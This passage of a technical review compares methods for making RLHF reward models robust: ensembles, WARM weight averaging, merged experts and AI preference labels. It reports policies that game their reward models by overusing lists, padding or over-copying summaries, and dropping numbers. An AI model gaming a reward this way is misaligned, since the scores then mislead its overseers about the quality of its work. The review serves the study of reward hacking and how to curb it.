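where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. (The paper prints the extra term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sum away from zero and must be a slip.) The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum. Adding a constant c to both scores leaves the first term alone and changes the second to η · (r⁺ + r⁻ + 2c)², which is zero when c = −(r⁺ + r⁻)/2. Training thus pulls the two scores towards equal distances on either side of zero, and a very small η is enough because the first term does not resist the shift.

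A reward of zero then marks roughly the midpoint between the two training answers for every ensemble member. For new prompts, how well the zero points align depends on how well the networks generalise. The factuality reward models needed no correction, because labels on individual examples already fix the zero point.

### Selecting the best of 64 answers

The table shows how often the largest T5 scored the selected answer above an answer from the unoptimised policy. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. N was 64 for the Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue.

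| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

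The pretrain ensemble ranks first in every row, followed by the finetune ensemble and then the single model. For summaries at the largest size, they won 90, 87.3 and 85.3 per cent of comparisons respectively. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave 2.0 of the pretrain ensemble's 4.7-point gain over a single model. In dialogue it gave 2.6 of 3.7 points, so the benefit of separate pretraining depends on the task.

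Model size mattered at least as much as the kind of ensemble. A pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries (85.0 against 85.3 per cent) and slightly better in dialogue. A developer choosing between them would have to compare the cost of five pretraining runs with that of one larger run.

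PaLM 2 also judged the answers chosen with the largest reward models. Single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble was significantly better than the finetune ensemble on summarization but not on dialogue.

### Training the policy against an ensemble

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalty weights λ, and ran each until it had roughly converged. The next table gives the scores that the largest T5 assigned to the dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models. The ensembles again used the mean.

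| KL weight λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays near its starting point and the choice of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained with a single reward model gets worse first. At λ = 0.025, it scored far below the one trained with the strongest penalty. With the pretrain ensemble, the policy could be optimised further before its score fell, and the score fell much less.

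Larger reward models delayed the decline. With 3 billion parameters, reducing λ from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered a single model's score slightly, from 2.32 to 2.25, but raised the finetune ensemble's from 2.48 to 2.56 and the pretrain ensemble's from 2.55 to 2.65. With 770 million parameters on the summary task, reducing λ from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the finetune ensemble's score from 1.66 to 1.56 but raised the pretrain ensemble's from 1.85 to 2.04. By this measure, pretrain ensembles were overoptimised only when their members were the smallest size.

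The evaluation with PaLM 2 covered only policies trained with the largest reward models, and it showed more cases where the win rate fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. An evaluator fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models apparently misses some of the decline in quality, so the table above may be optimistic.

Ensembles brought only small improvements on the factuality task, and whether their members shared pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the policies learned the same easy way to get a high score, which was to write very short summaries.

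### Hacks that survived the ensemble

The researchers then compared the policies' answers with those in the training data and found five habits that reinforcement learning had produced or exaggerated. They measured each habit while training policies against 770-million-parameter reward models, using either the pretrain ensemble or one of its members.

In dialogue, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were in list form, compared with about 50 per cent of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. The extra length partly explains the longer copied passages, since a longer summary has room for longer quotations. News summaries instead became shorter and included fewer numbers.

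In the Reddit data, the summaries annotators preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original posts. Reinforcement learning amplified these differences far beyond anything in the data.

The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. A small bias in the labels may still have caused it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model can become strongly biased towards a format when less than 1 per cent of its training data is biased. The preference could also come from pretraining, or from some other feature that lists tend to have. Eisenstein and colleagues' measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

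The five members also differed in how much they encouraged lists. The share of outputs formatted as lists reached about 50 per cent with three of the members and with the ensemble, which used the mean, so a majority was enough to shift the mean towards lists. A more cautious rule for combining the scores might have reduced the use of lists, but the published measurements cover only the mean.

In the news task, the reward model may have correctly scored what it was trained to measure, which is whether the article supports the summary. One article in the dataset reports fraud charges against four brothers and gives each brother's age and the years of the alleged offence. A summary that omits these figures cannot get them wrong, so omitting them is safe when only factual support counts. The summary is less useful without them, but the reward model was never trained to measure usefulness. Adding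 ensemble members with the same objective would not help, however they were pretrained.

### Why the members agree far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that an ensemble's members can disagree least about the strangest answers, even though their training data covers those answers least. Ensembles show uncertainty near the decision boundary, where a small change in a network would reverse its prediction. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

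Suppose, for example, that five reward models have all learned to favour longer answers, and add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. If one answer is a sentence longer than another, the models give a probability of 69 to 77 per cent that a person prefers the longer one. If it is ten sentences longer, every model gives a probability above 99.9 per cent, so their predictions are almost identical.

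The scores now range from 8 to 12 points, but this wider spread doesn't stop the policy from adding sentences. The minimum is 8, ten times what it was for a single extra sentence. The mean minus one standard deviation, a rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, also grows tenfold, from 0.86 to 8.6. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty would eventually stop the policy, because variance grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, but with λ = 0.5 it would do so only after 50 of them.

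Research on image and text classifiers supports this account. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, which is linear within each region of its inputs, is almost always highly confident far from its training data. In a two-dimensional test in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), ensembles of deep networks assigned low uncertainty to points far from any training example if the points were also far from the boundary between the classes. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an ensemble inherits this overconfidence if all its members have it. Language models are more complicated than these examples, so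 these results make the explanation plausible for reward models but don't prove it.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for how far an answer is from the preference data. Yu and colleagues later tried one such method, a novelty penalty, although it measures distance from the policy's ordinary answers rather than from the preference data.

Adding more members would not solve the problem either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained optimally on its average score approaches the result of training on a perfect reward. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so halving it takes four times as many. The proof assumes that the members are independent and that their errors cancel on average over all possible training runs. If reward models trained from new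 seeds keep overrating long summaries, the average converges to the wrong score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

### Pretraining that differs by more than a seed

Eisenstein and colleagues varied pretraining only in a limited way. All five networks had the same design and training objective, and their training text came from the same collection. Networks from different developers differ far more, and later work shows that some of these differences persist in reward models built on them.

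In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about love and relationships lower. To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised. Llama and Gemma came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then both differed from Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are very different from ordinary use, but the result supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that fine-tuning preserves much of the pretrained network's character.

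Combining reward models from different families should therefore remove some errors that changing the seed does not, but it may not remove the preference for lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same preference data. They rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. On average, the reward models scored the list version higher 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. In a sample of the training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer was structured.

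People in the study often liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. A mild preference for lists therefore becomes an error only when a policy learns to write lists regardless of the question.

Ready-made reward models may vary less than one would expect from their number. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that in December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a widely used test, were built on Llama 3 models. Even with four evaluators from different families, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that the reward rose while accuracy on maths problems fell.

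### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-N, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both found that ensembles do better than single reward models, and much of the difference between their conclusions comes from how they designed their experiments.

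The labels probably matter most. Averaging easily cancelled the effects of Coste and colleagues' random label errors, but human labels contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that bias every member in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues' finetune ensembles closely resemble Coste and colleagues', but they were trained on labels with these consistent tendencies, which the earlier experiment had left out.

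The two sets of best-of-N results hardly conflict. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at N = 64, a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, while Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 samples. The larger search is the better test of whether selection alone leads to overoptimisation, at least with the kind of labels Coste and colleagues used. The evidence that ensembles fail comes from reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline.

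The two groups also ran reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the reference score during a run, usually of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for up to 20,000 steps at each penalty weight. They argue that a policy partway through a run may not have found the highest reward available at its distance from the starting policy, so it provides weaker evidence of how far a reward model can be exploited.

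Coste and colleagues got better results in reinforcement learning from cautious rules for combining scores (the minimum and the variance penalty) than from the mean. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, however, the mean was usually at or near the top. On summaries, the mean of the largest pretrain ensemble won 90.0 per cent of comparisons, and the minimum won 88.3 per cent. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on that task. They probably help more in Coste and colleagues' setup, where random label errors and very small networks both made individual scores erratic.

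Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues examined the answers as well as the scores. A policy that doubles the length of its summaries can still get a higher score if the evaluator is biased toward long summaries. They found the five habits by reading the policies' answers and then counting lists, characters, copied passages and numbers.

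## Averaging the weights of reward models: Ramé et al., 2024

A prediction ensemble has to keep all its members in memory and run each of them on every answer. In January 2024, a month after Eisenstein and colleagues published their results, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"), which avoids this. They trained several reward models and then averaged their weights, or parameters, to get one network of the usual size.

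Ramé et al. also claimed, more surprisingly, that the averaged network is less affected by wrong preference labels than a prediction ensemble of the same models.

### From one network to several and back to one

The procedure starts with a single pretrained language model, fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The developer adds the usual single-score output layer and first trains only that layer, a step called linear probing. Every reward model starts with the same fitted layer.

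The next step is to train M copies of this network on the same preference data, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The copies train on the comparisons in different orders and with slightly different settings. Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) between 5 and 10 per cent. They trained each copy for 10,000 steps.

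The copies can also start from slightly different networks. The initial fine-tuning on good answers took 12,000 steps, and the researchers saved the network after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, then started some reward models from each saved version. They call this variant Baklava because its diagram is diamond-shaped like the pastry, with paths that spread out from the pretrained network and meet again in the average. It adds variety without extra fine-tuning, since the same run produces all three versions. Starting from a much earlier version would make the reward model far less accurate.

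Finally, the developer averages the copies:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M,

where φᵢ is the full list of parameters of reward model i. If a connection has a strength of 0.20 in one network and 0.26 in another, it has a strength of 0.23 in their average. The M original networks are then no longer needed. Training still takes M runs, though they can go on separate machines that never communicate, and scoring an answer costs the same as with one ordinary reward model.

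Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints of the reward model from a single training run. This worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar for averaging to add much.

### Why averaging two networks can work at all

Averaging the parameters of arbitrary neural networks is a bad idea. Suppose a reward model has two internal units. In network A, unit 1 detects politeness and adds to the score, while unit 2 detects repetition and subtracts from it. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives every answer the same score as network A. If we average the two, each unit responds half to politeness and half to repetition, and its effect on the score is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore gives every answer a score of zero, even though both original networks worked.

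Nothing makes networks trained from scratch store the same feature in the same parameters. Starting them from the same random values doesn't solve this, according to earlier research that Ramé and colleagues cite. Starting from the same pretrained network does help, because most of the learning happens before the runs separate, and fine-tuning changes the parameters too little to rearrange them.

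The technical name for the property that makes averaging possible is linear mode connectivity. Imagine moving in a straight line from the parameters of one reward model to those of another. The two are linearly connected if accuracy never drops below what one would get by interpolating between their accuracies:

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂), for every λ from 0 to 1.

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. If one model gets 76 per cent of pairs right and the other 74, the network halfway between them should get at least 75 per cent right. Ramé and colleagues observed this pattern in their reward models, but no theorem guarantees it.

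This condition only ensures that averaging does no harm. Averaging helps only if the midpoint does better than the two endpoints, which requires the copies to have learned somewhat different things. But copies that differ too much are no longer connected, so the researchers varied the settings only mildly.

Linear probing serves the same purpose. Without it, a randomly initialised output layer would cause large, arbitrary changes to the rest of the network at the start of training, distorting the pretrained features. Ramé's slides on the method report that averaging weights consistently matched or beat averaging scores, except without linear probing.

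WARM can only average models that share a common starting point, so a WARM model is in effect a finetune ensemble condensed into a single model. This rules out the ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, whose members came from separate pretraining runs. It also rules out combining models with different architectures, since their parameters don't correspond to each other.

### Why rare features lose more weight than common ones

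When the copies have similar weights, averaging those weights gives almost the same result as averaging their scores. This is because a network's output changes roughly linearly with small changes in its weights, and for a linear function the average of the outputs equals the output of the average. The results differ where weights in different layers multiply each other.

Suppose the effect of some feature on the score is the product of two parameters, one that detects the feature and one that turns the detection into reward. If the parameters are 1.0 and 1.0 in one network and 1.1 and 0.9 in another, averaging the scores gives 0.995 and averaging the parameters gives 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which is practically the same. But if only one network has learned the feature, so that the products are 1 × 1 and 0 × 0, averaging the scores gives 0.5 and averaging the parameters gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

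Ramé and colleagues generalise this to many runs and many features. In their simplified model, fⱼ equals 1 if a run has learned feature j, which happens with probability pⱼ, and 0 otherwise. The output layer gives each learned feature its ideal weight zⱼ and ignores the others. If xⱼ is the part of the input that carries feature j, then

one reward model: r(x) = Σ fⱼ · fⱼ · (zⱼ · xⱼ) = Σ fⱼ · (zⱼ · xⱼ), because fⱼ is either 0 or 1

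average of many models' scores: r(x) → Σ pⱼ · (zⱼ · xⱼ)

one network with averaged weights: r(x) → Σ pⱼ² · (zⱼ · xⱼ).

In the last line, pⱼ appears twice because the developer averages the detecting layer and the output layer separately. Each average multiplies the feature's strength by pⱼ, and the network multiplies the two factors together. This affects four kinds of feature as follows.

| Feature | Share of runs that learn it (p) | Weight in a prediction ensemble (p) | Weight after weight averaging (p²) |
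|---|---|---|---|
| Length, learned by every run | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A sign of quality that is easy to learn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A sign of quality that is hard to learn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An accident of one run | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The easily learned sign of quality outweighs the accident by 9 to 1 in the prediction ensemble and by 81 to 1 in the averaged network. Ramé and colleagues use this difference to explain why weight averaging should resist wrong labels. To fit a mislabelled pair, a reward model has to rely on some peculiarity of that pair, and different runs will probably rely on different peculiarities. Each therefore has a low p, and squaring p nearly removes its effect from the averaged network.

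The difference between the two methods is p − p², which is largest when half of the runs learn a feature and zero when all of them do. Neither method therefore reduces a preference for long answers, which every reward model picks up from the same labels. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect WARM to rely on length if all its members do.

Squaring can even make such a bias relatively stronger, because weight averaging favours features that all the runs learn, and these may include shortcuts. In the table, length counts for twice as much as the hard-to-learn sign of quality in the prediction ensemble, but four times as much in the averaged network.

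The derivation depends on strong assumptions. The feature vectors must be orthogonal, each input must consist of separate features plus a little noise, and each run must either learn a feature completely or miss it. The training data must be unlimited, so that the output layer is optimal for the features the run has learned. The result also describes the limit of very many runs, where the share of runs that learned a feature equals the probability of learning it.

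Some of these assumptions fit the intended use badly. Every feature in the model points towards the correct label, and with unlimited data there are no individual mislabelled pairs to memorise, so the explanation of label noise is an analogy rather than a proven result. The exact powers also do not carry over to real networks. For a network with L layers, the same assumptions give pᴸ instead of p². With ten layers, a feature that 90 per cent of runs learn would keep only 35 per cent of its weight, and it would outweigh the accidental one by more than three billion to one. Real differences between the two methods are far smaller.

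### Testing the idea with wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. The training data covered about 123,000 posts, with summaries written by versions of GPT-3. A large language model from Google's PaLM family supplied the preference labels instead of human annotators. According to Ramé's slides, the labeller had 340 billion parameters, the policy 8 billion and the reward models 1 billion.

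To test the reward models under distribution shift, the researchers built a test set of 92,000 pairs of summaries from a different source. PaLM models, some trained with RLHF and others not fine-tuned at all, generated the summaries with settings that made the text unusually varied.

With clean labels, the gains in accuracy were small. In the experiments that combined two reward models, single models and combinations all scored between about 75.8 and 76.5 per cent on the unfamiliar summaries. Averaging the weights did as well as averaging the scores, or very slightly better. With 92,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.14 points, so a gain of several tenths of a point is probably real but too small for most developers to notice.

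The researchers then swapped a quarter of the training labels at random and compared the two methods on four datasets. The accuracies in the next table are approximate and come from one pair of reward models and their combinations.

| Data | Accuracy | Weight averaging compared with averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
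| New pairs from the same source | 77–78% | Equal or slightly higher |
| Unfamiliar summaries | 71–72% | Higher |

On the swapped pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. A reward model that had memorised nothing would pick the better summary about 77 per cent of the time, as it does on new pairs, and so would agree with about 23 per cent of the wrong labels. The actual figures are about twice that, so the reward models had clearly memorised many of the wrong labels, and weight averaging reduced this memorisation only partly.

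Over many pairs of reward models, the two methods differed by up to about six percentage points on the swapped labels, but by no more than about two on the unfamiliar summaries. This pattern matches the prediction that weight averaging removes what only one run has learned, but it would also fit a simpler explanation. The averaged network fits all of the training data less closely, including the correctly labelled part, as happens with many regularization techniques. Ramé and colleagues didn't measure which features each run had learned or compare WARM with simpler remedies such as shorter training.

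As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the swapped labels were random, which suits averaging better than the consistent habits of human annotators would.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, the same data on which they reported their results. WARM with M = 6 is the average of the six best. This selection somewhat inflates the reported accuracies, but the comparison with single models is still reasonably fair because the researchers chose those by the same ranking. A developer who copies this method also needs labelled examples of the kind of text that the policy will write.

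### Selecting summaries with the averaged model

For best-of-N, the researchers used a PaLM policy that wrote 8 summaries of each of 15,000 posts and a T5 policy that wrote 1,000 summaries of each of 1,000 posts. To judge the chosen summaries, they had a larger, separately pretrained reward model score each one on its own and the AI labeller compare them two at a time. The larger model was right on 80.1 per cent of the unfamiliar pairs, compared with about 76 per cent for the small reward models.

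The labeller preferred the summary chosen by WARM to a randomly chosen one in up to 92.5 per cent of cases. Beating a random choice is easy, though, and single reward models did so too, so direct comparisons between the methods are more informative. With clean labels, summaries chosen by WARM with M = 6 won roughly 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons with those chosen by single models or by the two-member prediction ensemble. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, they won up to about 70 per cent. WARM's designers had expected it to help most when labels were noisy.

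Ramé and colleagues also repeated Gao and colleagues' design, in which the larger reward model labels the training data, and WARM again did better than the single models. They preferred the AI labeller for their main experiments because it seemed more realistic and labels from a single reward model changed how much the copies differed from each other.

A side result shows how hard it is to pick one good reward model. The second most accurate model on the unfamiliar summaries chose better T5 summaries than the most accurate one, even though that test set was designed to resemble the policy's output.

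### Training a policy against the averaged model

The reinforcement learning runs moved the policy much further than best-of-N did, to KL distances of several hundred, where reward hacking became severe. The runs used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with a KL penalty of 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for noisy ones.

The reference reward rose and then collapsed. WARM raised the peak and delayed the collapse, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. WARM also achieved a higher reference reward at the same KL distance from the starting policy, so slower training alone doesn't explain its advantage. The best KL penalty was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. Coste and colleagues had also found that an ensemble allows a smaller penalty.

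Averaging all ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six, but it did not produce a better policy at the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four models were less accurate on their own. The other models cannot outvote a weak one once its parameters are part of the average, so adding models helps only if they are good enough.

The best policy came from WARM with M = 6 after 3,500 training steps. The AI labeller preferred its summaries to those of the starting policy in 99.8 per cent of cases, but according to Ramé's slides, ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward model already reached 98.5 per cent. A comparison with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model is more useful. The WARM policy won 79.4 per cent of those comparisons, a much larger margin than one would expect from the tiny differences in accuracy.

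One limitation of this result is that the prediction ensembles always had just two members, because running more during training would have taken too much compute. Some of the advantage of WARM with six models over an ensemble of two may therefore come from the number of models. In the fairest comparison, where WARM and the ensemble used the same two reward models, WARM reached clearly higher reference rewards, while the ensemble was still prone to early reward hacking. Whether six averaged networks are as good as a six-member ensemble remains open, though this may matter little to a developer who lacks the compute to score each answer six times.

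The choice of judge is a more serious limitation. The same kind of prompted language model that produced the training labels also compared the final summaries, and no people rated them. The 79.4 per cent win rate is therefore good evidence that the policy exploited fewer of the errors that the reward models made in imitating the labeller, but it can't reveal errors in the labeller's own preferences. Ramé and colleagues relied on earlier findings that such labels agree with human ones about as well as people agree with each other.

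WARM averages the networks' weights into a single network that gives one score, so the developer can no longer take the lowest of several scores or penalise disagreement between them, as with a prediction ensemble. Ramé and colleagues count this as a limitation. It matters most where these cautious rules work better than taking the mean, as in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

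WARM needs M separate training runs. In *UMM-RM*, which first appeared in December 2025, Lingling Fu and Yongfu Xue proposed a way to produce the variety within a single run. They use a mixture of experts, a network with several versions of some of its layers and a small router that selects which versions process each piece of text.

Fu and Xue begin with an ordinary fine-tuned model and copy certain layers eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token and contributes 75 per cent of the layer's output. For each token, a router picks two, four or six of the other seven copies, which contribute the remaining 25 per cent. Fu and Xue train this enlarged network on preference data and then average the eight copies back into one. The shared expert keeps its 75 per cent share in the average, and a short extra training stage on 1,000 preference pairs sets the shares of the other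 seven.

As in WARM, averaging could plausibly work because all the copies start out identical. But if the seven routed experts have equal shares, each makes up only about 3.6 per cent of the merged layer, so the result is mostly the shared expert.

The main test used TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a reference reward model with 13 billion. During 3,000 steps of PPO, policies trained with the merged model generally reached higher reference scores than those trained with WARM or four-member prediction ensembles, provided that four or six routed experts had been active in training. The WARM model was the average of only three networks, trained with different learning rates.

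Merging cut the scoring time from 914 milliseconds per batch to 382, the same as an ordinary reward model. An ensemble of four separate models took 1,544. Training took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary model and four for the ensemble.

It is less clear that merging made the reward more robust, because the reference score still fell after its peak. With six active experts, the score peaked higher under the merged model but then declined, whereas under the unmerged mixture it generally rose throughout training. A developer who trains for a long time might therefore do better without merging. The size of the shared expert also mattered. When Fu and Xue cut its share from 75 to 10 per cent, the proxy reward rose late in training while the reference reward fell.

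GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also compared the policies' answers. The best version of the method won 36.4 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, lost 21.3 per cent and tied the rest. Against the policy trained on the mean of an ensemble, it won 22.0 per cent and lost 17.6 per cent. The version with four active experts lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won. These comparisons did not include WARM.

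The reward models in these experiments were also weak. On one standard set of human preferences about helpfulness, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model picked the preferred answer only 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and the best merged version reached 57.6 per cent. Improving on such a baseline is little evidence about large reward models, and Fu and Xue list their models' small size as a limitation.

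### Use in released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at each stage of fine-tuning, including reward modelling. It cites earlier research on weight averaging that WARM also builds on.

In the main WARM experiments, every reward model trained on the same comparisons. Ramé and colleagues suggested averaging reward models trained on different versions of the data, such as labels from different groups of annotators. This could reduce some biases that otherwise survive averaging. If only one group has a certain habit, only some of the reward models learn it, so p in their simplified model falls below 1. A preference that all the groups share would still remain.

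Google used WARM to train its open-weight Gemma 3 models. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage used improved versions of WARM and two other Google DeepMind methods, WARP, which averages the weights of policies, and BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N. The averaged reward models learned from human feedback, which the original experiments had not used. Other sources of reward included the results of running code and known answers to maths problems.

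The Gemma 3 models did much better than their predecessors, but Google changed many things at once. The report's experiments on individual design choices concern the architecture and image processing, so they don't show how much the averaged reward models contributed. Google's use of averaged reward models in Gemma 3 is evidence that the method is practical at scale and that its developers thought it worth keeping.

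Later Google models build on the same training setup. One is *TranslateGemma*, a version of Gemma 3 specialised in translation, which came out in January 2026. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes combining several reward models, one of which was a general-purpose model adapted from Gemma 3's setup. The others measured translation quality, including one that marks errors in specific stretches of text. Weight averaging could not have merged this ensemble into one model, because its members have different jobs.

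*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's fine-tuning as similar to Gemma 3's. The main difference it mentions is a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Google may well still be averaging reward models, but the report's description of fine-tuning does not name WARM and is too general to confirm this.

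## Preference labels from a language model: Harrison Lee et al., 2023

The preference labels in the WARM experiments came from a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) worked out how to produce such labels and tested whether they can replace human ones. Anthropic had introduced RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) in 2022, but had trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, which left open how AI labels compared with human ones.

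### From a prompt to a label

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not to judge answers. Its prompt begins with instructions, which can be one sentence or a detailed guide like those human annotators get. A few worked examples may follow. The Reddit post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=".

The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one, so the model doesn't need to write anything at this point. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.15, the label is 0.75 for the first summary and 0.25 for the second.

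The model can also write out its reasoning before giving a preference. In that case, the prompt ends with a request to discuss each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers add the model's discussion and then the usual ending to the prompt, and read the two probabilities.

A reward model can learn from these fractional labels directly. If p is the label for answer y₁ and Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the loss is

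−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ).

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, so a label of 0.75 gives a minimum at a score difference of about 1.1. With a label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss.

### Cancelling the effect of order

Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Harrison Lee and colleagues therefore asked the labeller about every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose the labeller gives these probabilities for summaries A and B.

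| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Either query alone would favour the summary that came first. Coming first adds 0.2 to a summary's score here. Averaging the two queries cancels this effect and leaves a mild preference for A.

Averaging over the two orders cancels position bias exactly only if position shifts the probability by a fixed amount. If it instead shifts the log-odds by 3, a labeller that would otherwise prefer A with a probability of 0.73 gives A 0.98 when A comes first and 0.12 when B does. The average is 0.55, which still favours A but only slightly, so strong position bias removes information from the label even after averaging.

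Smaller labellers showed more position bias. When each pair of summaries was shown in both orders, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest version, Extra-Small, did so for 56 per cent. In these cases, Large nearly always chose the first summary shown, while Extra-Small nearly always chose the second.

### Agreement with people

With the best prompt for each task, the labels matched the human preference in 78.0 per cent of summary pairs, 69.1 per cent of pairs about helpfulness in dialogue and 72.1 per cent of pairs about harmlessness. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The summary result is slightly above the 73 to 77 per cent of pairs on which human annotators agree with each other, but the researchers tested the labeller only on summary pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which are probably easier.

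The size of the labelling model affected agreement far more than the wording of the prompt. On summaries, agreement fell to 73.8 per cent with a smaller PaLM 2 and to 62.7 per cent with the smallest. Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict usually raised agreement by about a point. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only with harmlessness, and eight examples cut agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. Sampling 16 rationales and averaging their verdicts also lowered agreement, by up to five points.

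### Policies trained on AI and human labels

For each task, the researchers then trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a policy. All the reward models and policies were PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Humans judged the final comparisons, unlike in the experiments on ensembles and WARM. The corrected figures estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

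| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised training only | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against supervised training only | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and AI labels did equally well. Much of the gain on summaries came from length, by about the same amount for both kinds of label. For harmlessness, raters judged each reply by itself, and they rated 64 per cent of replies harmless after supervised training only, 76 per cent after training on human labels and 88 per cent after training on AI labels.

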